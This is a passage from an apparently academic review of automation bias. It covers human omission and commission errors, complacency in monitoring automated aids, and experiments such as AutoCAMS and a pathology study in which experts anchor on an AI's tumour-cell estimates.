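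The prescribing experiment gives some idea of how much this difference matters. When the software was off, students knew nothing was checking their prescriptions, and they missed 49 percent of the dangerous medicines. When it was on but faulty, they missed 78 percent, even though they had no more information about those medicines than without it. The most natural explanation is that they took the absence of an alert as approval.

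However, false alerts may have caused some of this increase. Whenever the software failed to flag a danger, it also gave a false alert about a safe medicine for the same patient. A student who removed the safe medicine may have felt that the problem was solved and stopped looking. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to include some patients who were in danger but for whom the software gave no alerts at all.

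The same distinction matters when interpreting experiments with AI. If an AI tool labels each image "normal" or "abnormal", researchers can plant both false negatives and false positives. Accepting a false "normal" is still a commission error, though, so the experiment doesn't test omission. Neither of the 2026 AI experiments described earlier, by Rosbach and colleagues and by Roy and colleagues, tests how people respond when a tool is silent. A test of omission errors needs a tool that marks problems and is otherwise silent, and a comparison with people who know they have no tool.

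### Did the same people make both errors?

Some people certainly made both errors, although Skitka and Lyell and colleagues report separate totals for each error and not the number of people who made both. We can work out a minimum from the totals. Of the 120 medical students, 95 made an omission error on the short, uninterrupted task with faulty software, and 83 made a commission error on it. If as few students as possible made both, the number is

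95 + 83 − 120 = 58

So at least 58 students, nearly half, made both errors while prescribing for a single patient.

By a similar argument, more than a third of the students in Skitka's first experiment must have made both errors. The students missed an average of 2.44 unannounced events, and none could miss more than six, so at least 41 percent missed one or more. All but one student followed at least one wrong directive.

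This overlap is weaker evidence for a shared disposition than it may seem, because when most people make each error, many will make both even if the two are unrelated. If omission and commission errors had been independent among the medical students, we would expect about 120 × 0.79 × 0.69, or 66 students, to make both. The true number could be anywhere from 58 to 83. A number well above 66 would suggest that the same students tended to make both errors, and one well below it that different students did.

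Even a number near 83 would be hard to interpret, because both errors concerned the same patient. If removing the safe medicine led students to stop looking for the dangerous one, the commission error would have caused the omission error, and the two could occur together without any lasting difference between students. A better test would compare each student's omission errors on some patients with their commission errors on others.

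The false fire warning is even less informative about individual differences. Virtually every pilot shut down the engine, so there was almost no variation in commission errors to correlate with omission errors. Wickens and colleagues could not look for a correlation at all, because each participant met only one kind of failure. Their design was reasonable, since a person who has just seen the aid fail in one way may be more careful when it fails in another. But researchers then have to choose between observing each person's response to a first failure and observing both errors in the same person.

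## Is missing what the aid missed the same as complacency?

A student who misses a gauge in the red because the monitoring aid gave no alert has made an omission error. Aviation researchers worried about such lapses before anyone used that term, and called them complacency. Complacency now usually means monitoring an automated system less than an appropriate standard requires, so that its failures may go unnoticed. It may well cause many omission errors. But it is a behavior, not an outcome like an omission error, and either can occur without the other.

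### From incident reports to a definition

The term "complacency" comes from reports of aviation incidents. US pilots and air traffic controllers can confidentially report mishaps to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). Gawron (2019), in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, quotes the system's definition of complacency as self-satisfaction that may result in "non-vigilance based on an unjustified assumption ...". Earl Wiener, who studied cockpit automation, described it in 1981 as a psychological state with a low index of suspicion. In the title of his paper, he asked whether the term was useful for air safety at all.

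Both definitions describe a state of mind, which is hard to establish from an incident report. Later definitions focus on behaviour. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, list three features that most of them share: a person monitors an automated system, monitors it less than they should, and performs worse as a result. Performing worse can mean missing a failure or noticing it late.

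Researchers can show that someone monitored too little only if they know how much monitoring would have been enough. They seldom know this, so many have inferred complacency from the missed or late detection itself. Singh, Tiwari and Singh define complacency as the inability to detect an automation malfunction. Missing what the aid missed is then complacency by definition, so calling it complacency doesn't explain why people miss things.

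Incident reports suggest that self-satisfaction only partly explains failures to monitor. Gawron describes an analysis by Jones and Endsley of 143 ASRS incidents in which people had lost track of their situation. Failure to monitor was the main problem, and the most frequent reason for it was distraction by another task. Jones and Endsley listed over-reliance on automation as a separate reason. Gawron's example of distraction is the Eastern Air Lines jet that crashed near Miami in 1972. The crew were preoccupied with a landing-gear light and did not notice that the autopilot was no longer holding their altitude. Too much trust in the autopilot could explain this, but so could simply being busy.

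### The monitoring experiments

An early laboratory test found almost no sign of complacency. Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, had 40 students watch a simulated radar screen for two hours. Sixteen aircraft moved along two flight paths, and the students had to notice whenever two aircraft on the same path were at the same altitude. Half of the students had an aid that announced these conflicts, but it missed two, one during the first half-hour and one near the end.

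Students with the aid caught 35 of the 40 conflicts that it missed (two for each of 20 students), and students without an aid caught 36 of the same 40. Thackray and Touchstone had expected the students with the aid to search less, and so to miss more of these conflicts. The aid's only clear effect was a delay at the first failure, when students with the aid took an average of 28.2 seconds to notice the conflict, compared with 14.1 seconds for the others. By the second failure the averages were 26.0 and 23.9 seconds, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

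This was effectively an experiment on omission errors, since the aid only gave alerts and the students did everything else. But Skitka found that a similar aid raised the omission rate from 3 to 41 percent.

The 1989 experiment was too small to rule out a sizeable effect. Every miss happened in the last half-hour, when students with the aid caught 15 of 20 conflicts and students without it caught 16. With so few observations, an increase of as much as 30 percentage points in the miss rate due to the aid could have gone undetected.

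Thackray and Touchstone thought their instructions might have kept the students alert. They had told those with the aid that it would miss a few conflicts and that backing it up was an important part of their job. Afterwards, the two groups reported similar effort and attentiveness. But Skitka's students also knew their aid could fail, so a warning can't fully explain the difference. It may also have helped that Thackray and Touchstone's students had little else to do. Everything they had to notice was on one radar screen, whereas Skitka's students also had to keep a symbol on a moving target.

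Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested whether competing tasks affect how well people catch malfunctions that automation misses. In two experiments, 40 participants flew a simulated aircraft for four half-hour sessions. They tracked a target and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. Participants had to catch the malfunctions the routine missed.

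For some participants, the routine caught a constant proportion of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, it switched between the two every ten minutes. Participants with the constant routine detected 33 percent of the malfunctions it missed, compared with 82 percent for those with the variable routine. The difference emerged after about 20 minutes.

The variation in reliability itself seems to have improved monitoring, perhaps because each bad spell reminded people to check. People with varying automation don't seem to have learned to watch it just by seeing more failures, because the two groups saw roughly as many on average. The constant group included people whose automation was always poor as well as people whose automation was always good. When monitoring was the only task, people detected nearly all of the failures, whether or not the automation's reliability varied.

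The figures of 33 and 82 percent compare two kinds of automation, so they don't show how many malfunctions people would have caught without automation. Merritt and colleagues mention a later study that did compare people with and without automation. People detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but even then they did worse than people who monitored by hand.

The automation in the 1993 experiments also failed many times in each session, while a real cockpit system may work for years without failing. Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman therefore ran a study in 1996 in which the automation failed only once, early or late in a half-hour session. When people had several tasks to do, fewer of them caught the failure if it came late. So people can lose the habit of checking after a short run of good performance, even without any earlier failures to judge the automation by.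 Some of this decline may have nothing to do with automation, though, because in Thackray and Touchstone's experiment, students without an aid also made all their misses late.

### Attention moved to other tasks

The result that people monitor well when they have nothing else to do has changed what many researchers mean by complacency. If trust in the automation were enough to make people careless, they should be careless whether or not they have other work. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review instead concluded that people with several tasks tend to favour the ones they do by hand over the one that the automation is doing. On this account, a complacent pilot isn't necessarily relaxed or self-satisfied, and may be working hard on something else. (Neville Moray argued that the choice may even be rational, since a very reliable system needs little checking.)

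Eye-tracking studies support this account. Merritt and colleagues cite several in which people who missed the automation's failures looked less at the part of the screen that showed the automated task. This is better evidence than the misses alone because eye tracking measures how much people monitored the task, separately from whether they caught the failures.

But where people look only partly explains complacency. Two groups of researchers tried to cure it by moving the automated task to the centre of the screen, where people could hardly avoid looking at it, and both failed. People can apparently look straight at a gauge without registering what it shows, and an eye tracker would wrongly record that as good monitoring.

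The account also needs a comparison with people who have no automation, because anyone with three tasks will sometimes neglect one. Researchers can attribute the neglect to automation only if people with automation neglect the task more than people doing all three by hand.

### One event with two descriptions

Suppose someone is steering a simulated aircraft while software monitors the gauges. A gauge enters the red zone, and both the software and the person miss it. Parasuraman and colleagues would record this as an undetected automation failure and take it as a sign of complacency, while Skitka would record it as an omission error. The event itself gives no reason to prefer one description over the other.

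Unsurprisingly, research on complacency and automation bias has converged. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that the two are different manifestations of overlapping phenomena, with attention playing a central role. But the overlap is only partial, and the two can differ in several ways.

Complacency research usually studies continuous supervision, such as a pilot monitoring an autopilot. A fault can develop at any time, so the pilot has to keep deciding whether to check the instruments. Many decision aids instead support a series of separate decisions, such as a doctor's prescriptions, each of which the doctor has to approve. A pilot who checks too rarely may not look at the instruments at all during a failure, whereas the doctor has the prescription in front of them even when the software gives no warning.

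Omission errors also occur when no other task competes for attention. Readers in the 2004 mammography experiment had only one task, yet those using the software missed more of the cancers it left unmarked than those reading without it. Complacency can't explain this difference if it means shifting attention to another task. But the readers using the software may have searched the unmarked parts of the image less thoroughly, which would be complacency in a broader sense.

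Finally, complacency is something people do over a period of time, while an omission error either happens or doesn't at a particular moment. How much of one leads to the other depends on how long a problem remains visible. Suppose that a person checks a gauge every T seconds and always notices a fault when they look. If a fault begins at a random moment and lasts for d seconds, where d is less than T, the chance of missing it is

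P(miss) = 1 − d/T

Skitka's gauges stayed in the red for ten seconds if nobody reset them. Someone who checked every 30 seconds would miss two-thirds of these faults. Thackray and Touchstone's conflicts lasted for 90 seconds, so the same person would miss none. Although a radar screen takes longer to check than a gauge, the same monitoring behaviour can still produce many omission errors in one experiment and none in another. This may partly explain why the 1989 experiment found a delay instead of extra misses. With a 20-second deadline, some of the delayed detections would probably have been misses.

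People can be complacent without making an omission error. A driver who stops reading road signs because the navigation app is on may be monitoring far too little, but if the app announces every exit on that trip, the driver won't miss one. Most complacency probably leads to no omission error, since most automation works most of the time. A hospital or airline that looks for complacency only after an error will find only the cases where the automation also failed.

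People can also make omission errors without being complacent. If Alberdi and colleagues are right, some mammogram readers saw an abnormality but dismissed it because the software had not marked it. These readers would have examined the whole image carefully but given too much weight to the missing mark, so more monitoring would not have helped. Someone who checks a gauge as often as they should can also miss a fault that comes and goes between checks.

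The careful mammogram reader's mistake looks more like a commission error than a lapse of monitoring, because the reader had the right information and let the aid's output override it. But someone who follows wrong advice because they never checked it has monitored the aid too little, so complacency may also cause some commission errors. Whether an error is one of omission or commission therefore doesn't by itself show whether the person monitored too little or misjudged what they saw.

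### Does complacency explain anything?

Some researchers doubt that complacency explains missed failures at all. *Human factors and folk models* (Dekker and Hollnagel, 2004) uses complacency as its main example of a "folk model", an everyday idea about the mind that researchers have adopted without making it precise.

Dekker and Hollnagel object that complacency substitutes one label for another instead of breaking a large idea down into things that researchers can measure. For example, someone may say that a pilot missed a warning because of complacency, then cite the missed warning as evidence of the complacency. They add that such ideas cannot be falsified, and that people easily stretch them to situations they were never meant to cover. They recommend that researchers focus less on uncertain states of mind and more on the characteristics of people's performance.

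Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008, in a paper mostly about related ideas such as trust in automation and situation awareness (knowing what is going on around you). They argued that many experiments support these ideas, that researchers can measure them separately from performance, and that the ideas lead to falsifiable predictions.

The early experiments partly support each side. Thackray and Touchstone predicted that students with the aid would miss more conflicts, and that the gap would widen towards the end of the session. The gap in misses did not appear, and the gap in speed was larger at the beginning. So a claim about complacency can fail a test. But instead of rejecting the idea, Thackray and Touchstone suggested that complacency might not be a significant problem over short periods and that the students might have been unusually motivated. This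 was a reasonable response to one small experiment, but a theory is very hard to refute in practice if its defenders can always appeal to motivation or to a longer session.

The 1993 experiments made the idea of complacency easier to refute by tying it to particular conditions. If complacency appears when people have competing tasks and the automation's reliability is constant, then good monitoring under both conditions counts against the idea. Even so, *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, which proposes a computer model of the process, says that the circumstances in which complacency occurs are well understood but that strong psychological theory had been lacking.

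The objection about labels seems right when the only evidence of complacency is the error. But suppose an eye tracker shows that a pilot who missed a warning had looked at the warning panel half as often as pilots without the automation did. This helps explain the miss, and the tracker could have shown that the pilot looked just as often as the others. Complacency in this sense is a step leading to the error, but the tracker doesn't show why the pilot looked less often. The cause could be trust, other work or tiredness.

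The experiments don't support treating complacency as a fault of character. In 1993, similar volunteers monitored well or badly depending on how many tasks they had and whether the automation's reliability varied. An investigator who calls a pilot complacent may still seem to have found such a fault, and the ASRS definition encourages this reading by referring to self-satisfaction.

### Are some people more complacent than others?

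People might still differ in how readily they become complacent, and psychologists have tried to measure this with questionnaires. If the same trait led some people to make both omission and commission errors, that would be good evidence that both kinds of error come from one disposition.

Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman published the first such questionnaire, the Complacency-Potential Rating Scale, in the early 1990s. Gawron reports that they developed it with 139 students and found similar results with another 175. People rate how far they agree with statements about everyday technology, such as that using a cash machine instead of a bank teller saves time. Most of the items are about whether automation is useful or trustworthy, and a person can think well of automation and still check what it does.

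In a 2001 study that Gawron summarises, Prinzel and colleagues tested whether the scale predicts behaviour. Forty students did tracking and fuel-management tasks by hand while monitoring an automated system for failures. Those who scored above the middle of the group on the scale were worse at monitoring. They were also worse at tracking, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that complacent people shift their attention to manual tasks, because that shift should have improved their tracking.

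A more general weakness of attention would explain both results. Scores on the scale correlated at 0.71 with scores on a questionnaire about everyday mental slips, such as failing to notice signposts, and at 0.60 with a tendency to get bored. So the scale may have picked out generally inattentive people, who would also do worse without automation. These correlations are uncertain because they come from only 40 students, but they are a reason not to treat a high score as a sign of over-reliance in particular.

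Merritt and colleagues developed a newer scale to fit the view of complacency as a shift of attention. They gave ten statements to 475 online workers and found that the answers formed two separate scales. *Alleviating Workload* measures willingness to hand tasks over to automation when busy, and *Monitoring* measures the belief that automation needs little watching once it is running. The correlation between them was only 0.14, or 0.21 in an analysis of half the sample that corrected for measurement error. People who like to delegate to automation are hardly more likely than others to think they can stop watching it. This counts against one general attitude of over-reliance, although attitudes in a questionnaire may differ from habits at work.

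To check whether the scales predict complacency, Merritt and colleagues asked the same people how often they would monitor automation in imagined situations, such as riding in a self-driving car while very busy. Scores on *Alleviating Workload* were almost unrelated to the answers, while scores on *Monitoring* were negatively related to them (coefficient −0.42). Merritt and colleagues interpret the negative result in two contradictory ways. In the results section, they write that people with high scores were less complacent, but in the discussion they write that these people preferred to monitor less. The second interpretation fits the questions better, because a high score means agreeing that monitoring is a waste of time, and the answers about the imagined situations ranged from "never" to "constantly" monitoring.

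Even on that interpretation, the result mainly shows that people who say monitoring is unnecessary also say they would do less of it. Merritt and colleagues acknowledge that imagined behaviour may differ from real behaviour, and recommend tests with eye tracking or real failures of an aid.

Their paper counts errors of both omission and commission as results of complacency, but it defines omission as failing to act on an accurate signal. A driver who ignores the app's correct instruction to leave the motorway seems to fit this definition, though that driver has relied on the app too little. The paper's definition of commission includes "overreliance on flawed systems", which is broad enough to cover a driver who misses the exit because the app was silent. A reader who took the terms in their usual sense could conclude that complacency is known to cause both errors.

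Merritt and colleagues didn't measure omission or commission errors, so their study can't show whether the same people make both. A direct test would have people complete the *Monitoring* scale before a task like Skitka's, with equal numbers of silent failures and wrong directives, and would also measure how well each person does without an aid. If the scale predicted the extra errors of both kinds that people made with the aid, a shared disposition would become much more plausible. If it predicted only the extra omissions, it would be measuring a tendency to stop looking, and the commission errors would need a different explanation.

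## Why do people follow advice that is wrong?

A driver who follows a navigation app past a no-entry sign into a one-way street makes a commission error, and may have done so in any of three ways. The driver may never have looked for a sign (*not checking*), may have looked at it without taking it in (*not registering*), or may have read it and decided that the app was more likely to be right (*discounting*).

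As Skitka argued, commission errors resemble omission errors if people don't check, but not if they check and discount what they find. A driver who looks but doesn't register what they see is closer to one who doesn't check, because both have failed to pay attention.

All three drivers end up in the same street, so the error alone doesn't show why each one followed the advice. To find out, researchers need a record of what the person looked at and a test of what the person took in.

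### A simulation that records checking

AutoCAMS, a computer simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system, provides such a record. The system automatically keeps oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within set limits. Occasionally a valve sticks open, a sensor fails or something else breaks, and a master alarm comes on. The participant has to work out which part has failed and order the right repair, then control the affected subsystem by hand for the minute the repair takes. As side tasks, the participant also writes down the carbon dioxide level every minute and clicks on an icon that appears at random.

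In most versions of the experiment, an aid called AFIRA names the cause of each fault. Participants can check its diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs of recent values. But the simulation normally hides these readings. Participants have to click on each one to see it for ten seconds, and the computer logs every click.

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) worked out in advance which readings would confirm or refute each diagnosis. Checking a diagnosis took two readings for simple faults and three or four for harder ones. The hardest took two readings and two test interventions in the system, because two different faults produced the same readings. A participant's checking score was the share of these steps they completed before ordering a repair.

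The score measures checking separately from error because someone can check everything and still make a mistake, or check very little and make none. The standard is strict because it counts every necessary step, whether or not it was worth the time.

The clicks show only that a reading was on the screen, not that the participant thought about it. Having to click also makes checking more deliberate than it is in many real settings, where people get some of the evidence without looking for it. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots had an aid for diagnosing ice on the wings or tail. When the aid was wrong, pilots tended to follow it even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. A failure to check doesn't easily explain this, because the pilots could feel the aircraft move without looking anywhere.

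### Checking everything and still going wrong

In their first experiment, Manzey and colleagues trained 56 engineering students to diagnose the faults by hand. They then gave 42 of them an aid and told these students that it was very reliable but not perfect, and that they should check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. The other 14 worked without an aid. The aid diagnosed 18 faults in a row correctly before it gave its first wrong diagnosis.

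Eighteen of the 42 students (43 percent) followed the wrong advice. Thirteen of the 14 students without an aid diagnosed the same fault correctly, so the students generally knew how to identify it.

Only 7 of the 18 students who followed the wrong advice had skipped any of the necessary checks. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong, and still ordered the wrong repair. The students who caught the error had not checked significantly more of the necessary readings than those who missed it. If skipped checks were the whole explanation, there should have been a clear difference.

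A comparison of three versions of the aid also gives no sign that less thorough checking led to more errors. One version only gave a diagnosis, another also listed the actions to take, and the most automated version carried out those actions once the student agreed. All three gave the same diagnoses, but students with the most automated version ordered the correct repair sooner, on average about 21 seconds after the alarm instead of 28. They also skipped more of the test interventions for the hardest faults. Yet 5 of these 14 students followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with 6 and 7 in the other two groups. Groups of 14 are too small to show that the amount of automation makes no difference.

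To find out why 11 students opened the right readings and still followed the aid, Manzey and colleagues compared how long students spent on each reading. While the aid was working, the students who later caught its error spent about as long on each reading as those who didn't. When the aid gave the wrong diagnosis, the students who caught the error slowed down sharply, while those who followed the aid kept to their usual pace.

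Someone who notices that a reading contradicts the diagnosis will probably stop to think about it, so the steady pace of the students who made the error suggests that they had noticed nothing unusual. Manzey and colleagues call this a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect and compare it to inattentional blindness, which is failing to see something in plain view because one's attention is elsewhere. They also cite a simulator study in which pilots looked at the display showing the autopilot's mode and still got the mode wrong.

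The timing evidence has two gaps, and Manzey and colleagues describe the data as "not fully conclusive". The comparison grouped together all the students who erred, including the 7 who had not checked everything, so it doesn't isolate the 11 whose behaviour it is meant to explain. A quick decision is also compatible with discounting, because a student who saw an odd reading and immediately thought "the aid must know" would not have slowed down either.

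### What people could report afterwards

To separate the two explanations, the researchers asked people what they had seen. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) first reported this experiment, and the 2012 paper reports it again as its second experiment, so the two papers provide only one set of results on this point.

The 88 participants, all engineering students, used the most automated version of the aid. The aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, after either 5 or 20 correct ones. This was its first failure for half of the students, while the other half had seen it fail once at the start. The simulation stopped as soon as a student accepted or rejected the final diagnosis. The student then had to say what the aid had proposed, which readings they had opened and how the critical readings related to one another.

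Only 11 students followed the wrong diagnosis. Six had skipped at least one necessary reading. The other five had opened everything, but four could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of these said the nitrogen flow had been normal, when it had been much lower. The fourth had looked at two readings but could not recall how they were related. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid, and he could give no clear reason for following it.

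| Route | How researchers identify it | First experiment (18 errors) | Second experiment (11 errors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not checking | The person left at least one necessary reading unopened | 7 | 6 |
| Not registering | The person opened every necessary reading but could not report the contradiction | 11, together with discounting | 4 |
| Discounting | The person opened every necessary reading and could report the contradiction | 11, together with not registering | 1 |

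Only 4 of the 77 students who had rejected the wrong diagnosis failed to recall all the readings they had checked, so the questions were not simply too hard. However, a reading that reveals a fault in the aid is much more memorable than one that seems to confirm its diagnosis, so these students had an advantage.

The three reports of normal nitrogen flow match what the aid's wrong diagnosis implied. A student who had paid no attention might have answered "I don't know". These students may instead have glanced at the reading and seen what the aid had led them to expect. They may also have seen the low value, dismissed it and then remembered it as normal, much as the pilots in the fire-warning experiment "remembered" signs of fire that were never there. If so, some of the errors counted as failing to register the reading were really cases of discounting it. Stopping the simulation immediately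 left little time for memories to change, but people's memory of the evidence can shift while they are deciding. A stronger test would interrupt some students after they opened the critical reading and before they decided.

The count for not checking is also less certain than it looks, because the six students who left out a reading might have made the error anyway. Five other students opened everything and still followed the aid, so even if the six had opened the missing reading, some of them might not have registered it. Manzey and colleagues note that almost all the students who had never seen the aid fail neglected some checking, but only a minority of them made the error.

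The main limitation is the small number of cases. One case of discounting in 11 errors is compatible with a true share of anywhere from almost zero to about 40 percent. The error rate also differed between the experiments. In the first, 5 of 14 students with the most automated aid followed its first wrong diagnosis after 18 correct ones. In the second, 3 of 22 did so after 20 correct ones. The experiments are good evidence that people can check everything and still follow wrong advice, since at least 16 students did, but much weaker evidence of how common each route to error is, even among engineering students using this simulation.

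### The attentional model

Not checking and not registering are both failures of attention, and so are many omission errors. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey used this similarity to propose a single model of how people come to miss an aid's failures and to follow its wrong advice. It has four steps:

1. The person, the aid and the situation together create a *complacency potential*, a readiness to leave the work to the aid. For example, it may be high for someone who thinks well of automation, has an aid that works consistently and has several other tasks to do.
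2. This potential leads to an *attentional bias*. The person looks less often at the information behind the aid's output, or looks at it with less thought.
3. The person loses awareness of the situation. What they believe about the gauges, the road or the patient now comes from the aid and not from their own observation.
4. If the aid then misses a problem, the person makes an omission error. If the aid gives wrong advice, the person makes a commission error.

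Two feedback loops connect the outcome to the first step. Most of the time the aid is right, so neglecting the information behind it does no harm. The person learns that checking is unnecessary, which raises the complacency potential further. Noticing a failure lowers it. A driver might stop reading road signs over months of good directions, then start again after the app sends them down a farm track.

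On this model, errors of omission and commission have the same cause. The first three steps are the same for both, and a person who has stopped paying attention could make either error. Which one they make depends only on how the aid fails.

The second AutoCAMS experiment supports the loop that starts when an aid fails. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, students trusted it less, and their trust recovered only slowly as it diagnosed later faults correctly. On average they opened 97 percent of the necessary readings, compared with 92 percent among students who had not seen it fail. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, 2 of the 44 students who had seen it fail earlier followed it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not.

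The evidence for the loop that starts with success is weaker. Students who had seen no failures came to trust the aid more over the first three half-hour blocks, but they didn't significantly reduce their necessary checks. Errors also weren't more common after a longer run of success. Among students who had seen no earlier failure, 6 of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after 5 correct ones, and 3 of 22 did after 20. In the first experiment, students looked at fewer readings over time, but the ones they dropped were useful rather than necessary, which Manzey and colleagues describe as checking more efficiently. A few hours in a laboratory may be too short to show a habit that takes months or years to form at work.

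The AutoCAMS experiments also can't show that both errors have the same cause, as the model claims. The master alarm came on for every fault and the aid always offered a diagnosis, so students in the two main experiments had no opportunity to make an omission error. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey examined both errors in a smaller study with the same kind of task, *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008). People who had experienced missed alarms in training later made fewer omission errors but no fewer commission errors. If that result holds up, people don't have a single complacency potential towards an aid, because they can doubt that no alarm means no fault while still accepting the aid's diagnoses.

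Parasuraman and Manzey say that attention accounts for many cases of automation bias but not all. The other cases could include people who notice a contradiction and discount it. The student who knew that the readings contradicted the aid had not lost awareness of the situation, so his error doesn't fit the third step of their model.

They also exclude people who lack the knowledge to check the advice. A tourist who follows an app past a sign in a language they can't read may be paying full attention, and looking harder at the sign wouldn't help. The AutoCAMS students had hours of training and had passed a test, so the simulation is well suited to studying attention but poorly suited to studying people who use an aid because they couldn't do the task themselves.

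The idea that people can check information without registering it makes the model harder to refute. If people who check too little are inattentive, and people who check everything but still make the error are inattentive too, almost any commission error can count in the model's favour. Asking students what they had seen reduces this problem, because a student who could report the contradiction would have been evidence against an attentional explanation. But that part of the evidence rests on five people's answers, and Manzey co-authored both the model and the experiments. Tests by other groups that record more commission errors would be valuable.

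### When the contradicting evidence is one's own estimate

In AutoCAMS, a reading that contradicts the aid shows that the aid is wrong. Much AI advice can't be checked this way, and the main evidence against it is the user's own uncertain judgement. People may then follow wrong advice for a different reason: they notice that they disagree with the AI and move towards its answer.

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 participants, nearly all of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Doctors need this figure to know whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA for a genetic test. Two weeks later, the participants estimated the percentages for the same images again, with an AI model's estimate on the screen. The model was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

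Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25 percent as the true value, since a common sequencing method needs at least that proportion. In 38 of the 560 assessments made with the AI, an expert whose first estimate was correct followed the AI to an incorrect one, which gives the commission rate of about 7 percent mentioned earlier. In another 29, an expert whose first estimate was incorrect followed the AI to a correct one.

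The 7 percent is not comparable with the 43 percent in AutoCAMS, because its denominator includes assessments in which the AI was right or the expert was wrong from the start. In those assessments, the AI could not have turned a correct judgement into a wrong one. The rate among cases where the expert was right and the AI was wrong must be higher than 7 percent. But some of the 38 experts' estimates may have crossed the line for reasons unrelated to the AI, and there was no second round without the AI to check this.

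The experiment was also designed to measure *anchoring*, the tendency of an initial number to pull later estimates towards it. A common measure of how far people move is the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the AI, and a weight of 1 means they adopted its answer completely. Rosbach and colleagues used a variant of this measure and found an average of 0.51. They also fitted a statistical model that predicted each final estimate from the expert's first estimate and the AI's. In this model, the expert's own estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had a weight of 0.44.

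Taken at face value, these weights suggest that experts roughly split the difference. Suppose that a sample contains 15 percent tumour cells, an expert first estimates 20 percent and the AI says 40. Ignoring the model's constant, the final estimate would be

0.55 × 20 + 0.44 × 40 = 28.6

The expert has moved less than halfway to the AI's answer but has crossed the 25 percent threshold, so the shift counts as a commission error. Yet the expert may have examined the image carefully and noticed the disagreement. This is a mild form of discounting, in which the person gives their own evidence less weight without rejecting it.

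Settling on a number between one's own estimate and the AI's can be reasonable, because averaging two estimates with independent errors often gives a more accurate result than either alone. The experts' average error fell when they had the AI, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without time pressure and from 15.3 to 12.2 with a ten-second limit. In the classic demonstrations of anchoring, the number that shifts people's estimates is irrelevant, so any movement towards it is an error, but an estimate from a fairly accurate AI is relevant, and moving towards it is a bias only if the person moves too far.

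The weights are also a flawed measure of the AI's influence. Suppose a sample contains 50 percent tumour cells, and an expert first estimates 30 percent while the AI estimates 48. Two weeks later, the same expert might estimate 45 just by looking more carefully. The weight of advice would then be 15/18, or 0.83, even if the expert had never seen the AI's estimate. An accurate AI's estimate and an expert's second estimate both tend to be closer to the truth than a bad first guess, so they tend to be close to each other.

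This could also affect the statistical model. If the AI's errors and the expert's errors on each occasion were all independent and about the same size, the model would weight the AI's estimate and the expert's first estimate nearly equally, even for experts who ignored the AI. In practice, experts probably repeat some of their errors on the same image, which would give their own first estimate more weight. So the AI very likely did influence them, but by less than 0.44 suggests.

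The same caution applies to the finding that experts gave the AI a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their first estimate, and only 0.30 when it was further away. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that the experts probably recognised the poorer advice but couldn't fully disregard it. That may be right, but the difference in weights may not show discounting. In many of the cases where the AI was closer, the expert's first estimate was unusually bad, and a second look alone would have moved it towards the AI's.

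The results on time pressure don't settle the matter either. If commission errors came mostly from a lack of checking, a ten-second limit should have made them more common, but there were 19 with the limit and 19 without. Errors under time pressure were larger on average (27.8 percentage points from the truth, compared with 19.4), but with so few cases and such wide variation, that difference could be due to chance. Pathologists also usually make these estimates quickly, so ten seconds may have been enough for a proper look.

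Experts shifted less towards the AI if they had more years of experience or had been more confident in their first estimate. We would expect this if people weigh an aid's ability against their own. But experienced experts may also be more consistent from one occasion to the next, and Rosbach and colleagues' variant of the weight counts any change of mind as dependence on the AI, even a change away from the AI's estimate.

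Discounting may therefore be rare when an instrument plainly contradicts the aid and much more common when the only contradiction comes from the person's own judgement. The pathology experiment can't confirm this, because it recorded the experts' estimates but not what they looked at or thought about. To measure the AI's influence properly, researchers could randomly assign experts different AI estimates for the same image. Any systematic difference between their final answers would then come from the AI. Recording where the experts looked, and asking them to describe the image before giving a final answer, would help show whether those who followed a bad estimate had stopped examining the tissue or had examined it and deferred to the AI.

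## Do people respond separately to an alarm and to its absence?

Someone whose smoke alarm goes off whenever they make toast will soon learn to ignore it. But when it is silent, they can still reasonably assume there is no fire, because an alarm that sensitive would probably detect one.

Joachim Meyer distinguished *compliance* from *reliance* in papers from 2001 and 2004. Compliance means acting as if there is a problem when the aid gives an alarm, and reliance means taking no action when the aid is silent. Reliance in this sense is narrower than over-reliance, which can involve either response. The owner of the smoke alarm has low compliance and high reliance.

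In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) link each response to a different error. Undue compliance, or following a wrong alarm, leads to commission errors. Undue reliance, or failing to act because there was no alarm, leads to omission errors. They count inaction as reliance only if the absence of an alarm is the reason for it. For example, a driver who never meant to change lanes isn't relying on the blind-spot light being off.

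If people have a single level of trust in an aid, anything that raises it should make both errors more likely. If they judge alarms and silences separately, they could be prone to one error but not the other. Experiments on compliance and reliance can therefore help show whether the two errors share a cause.

The mapping has limits. An omission error doesn't prove undue reliance, because an aid can cause omissions in other ways. Accepting a false report of "normal" also doesn't fit the mapping well, because it is reliance in Meyer's sense but a commission error by the standard definitions.

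### What each response should depend on

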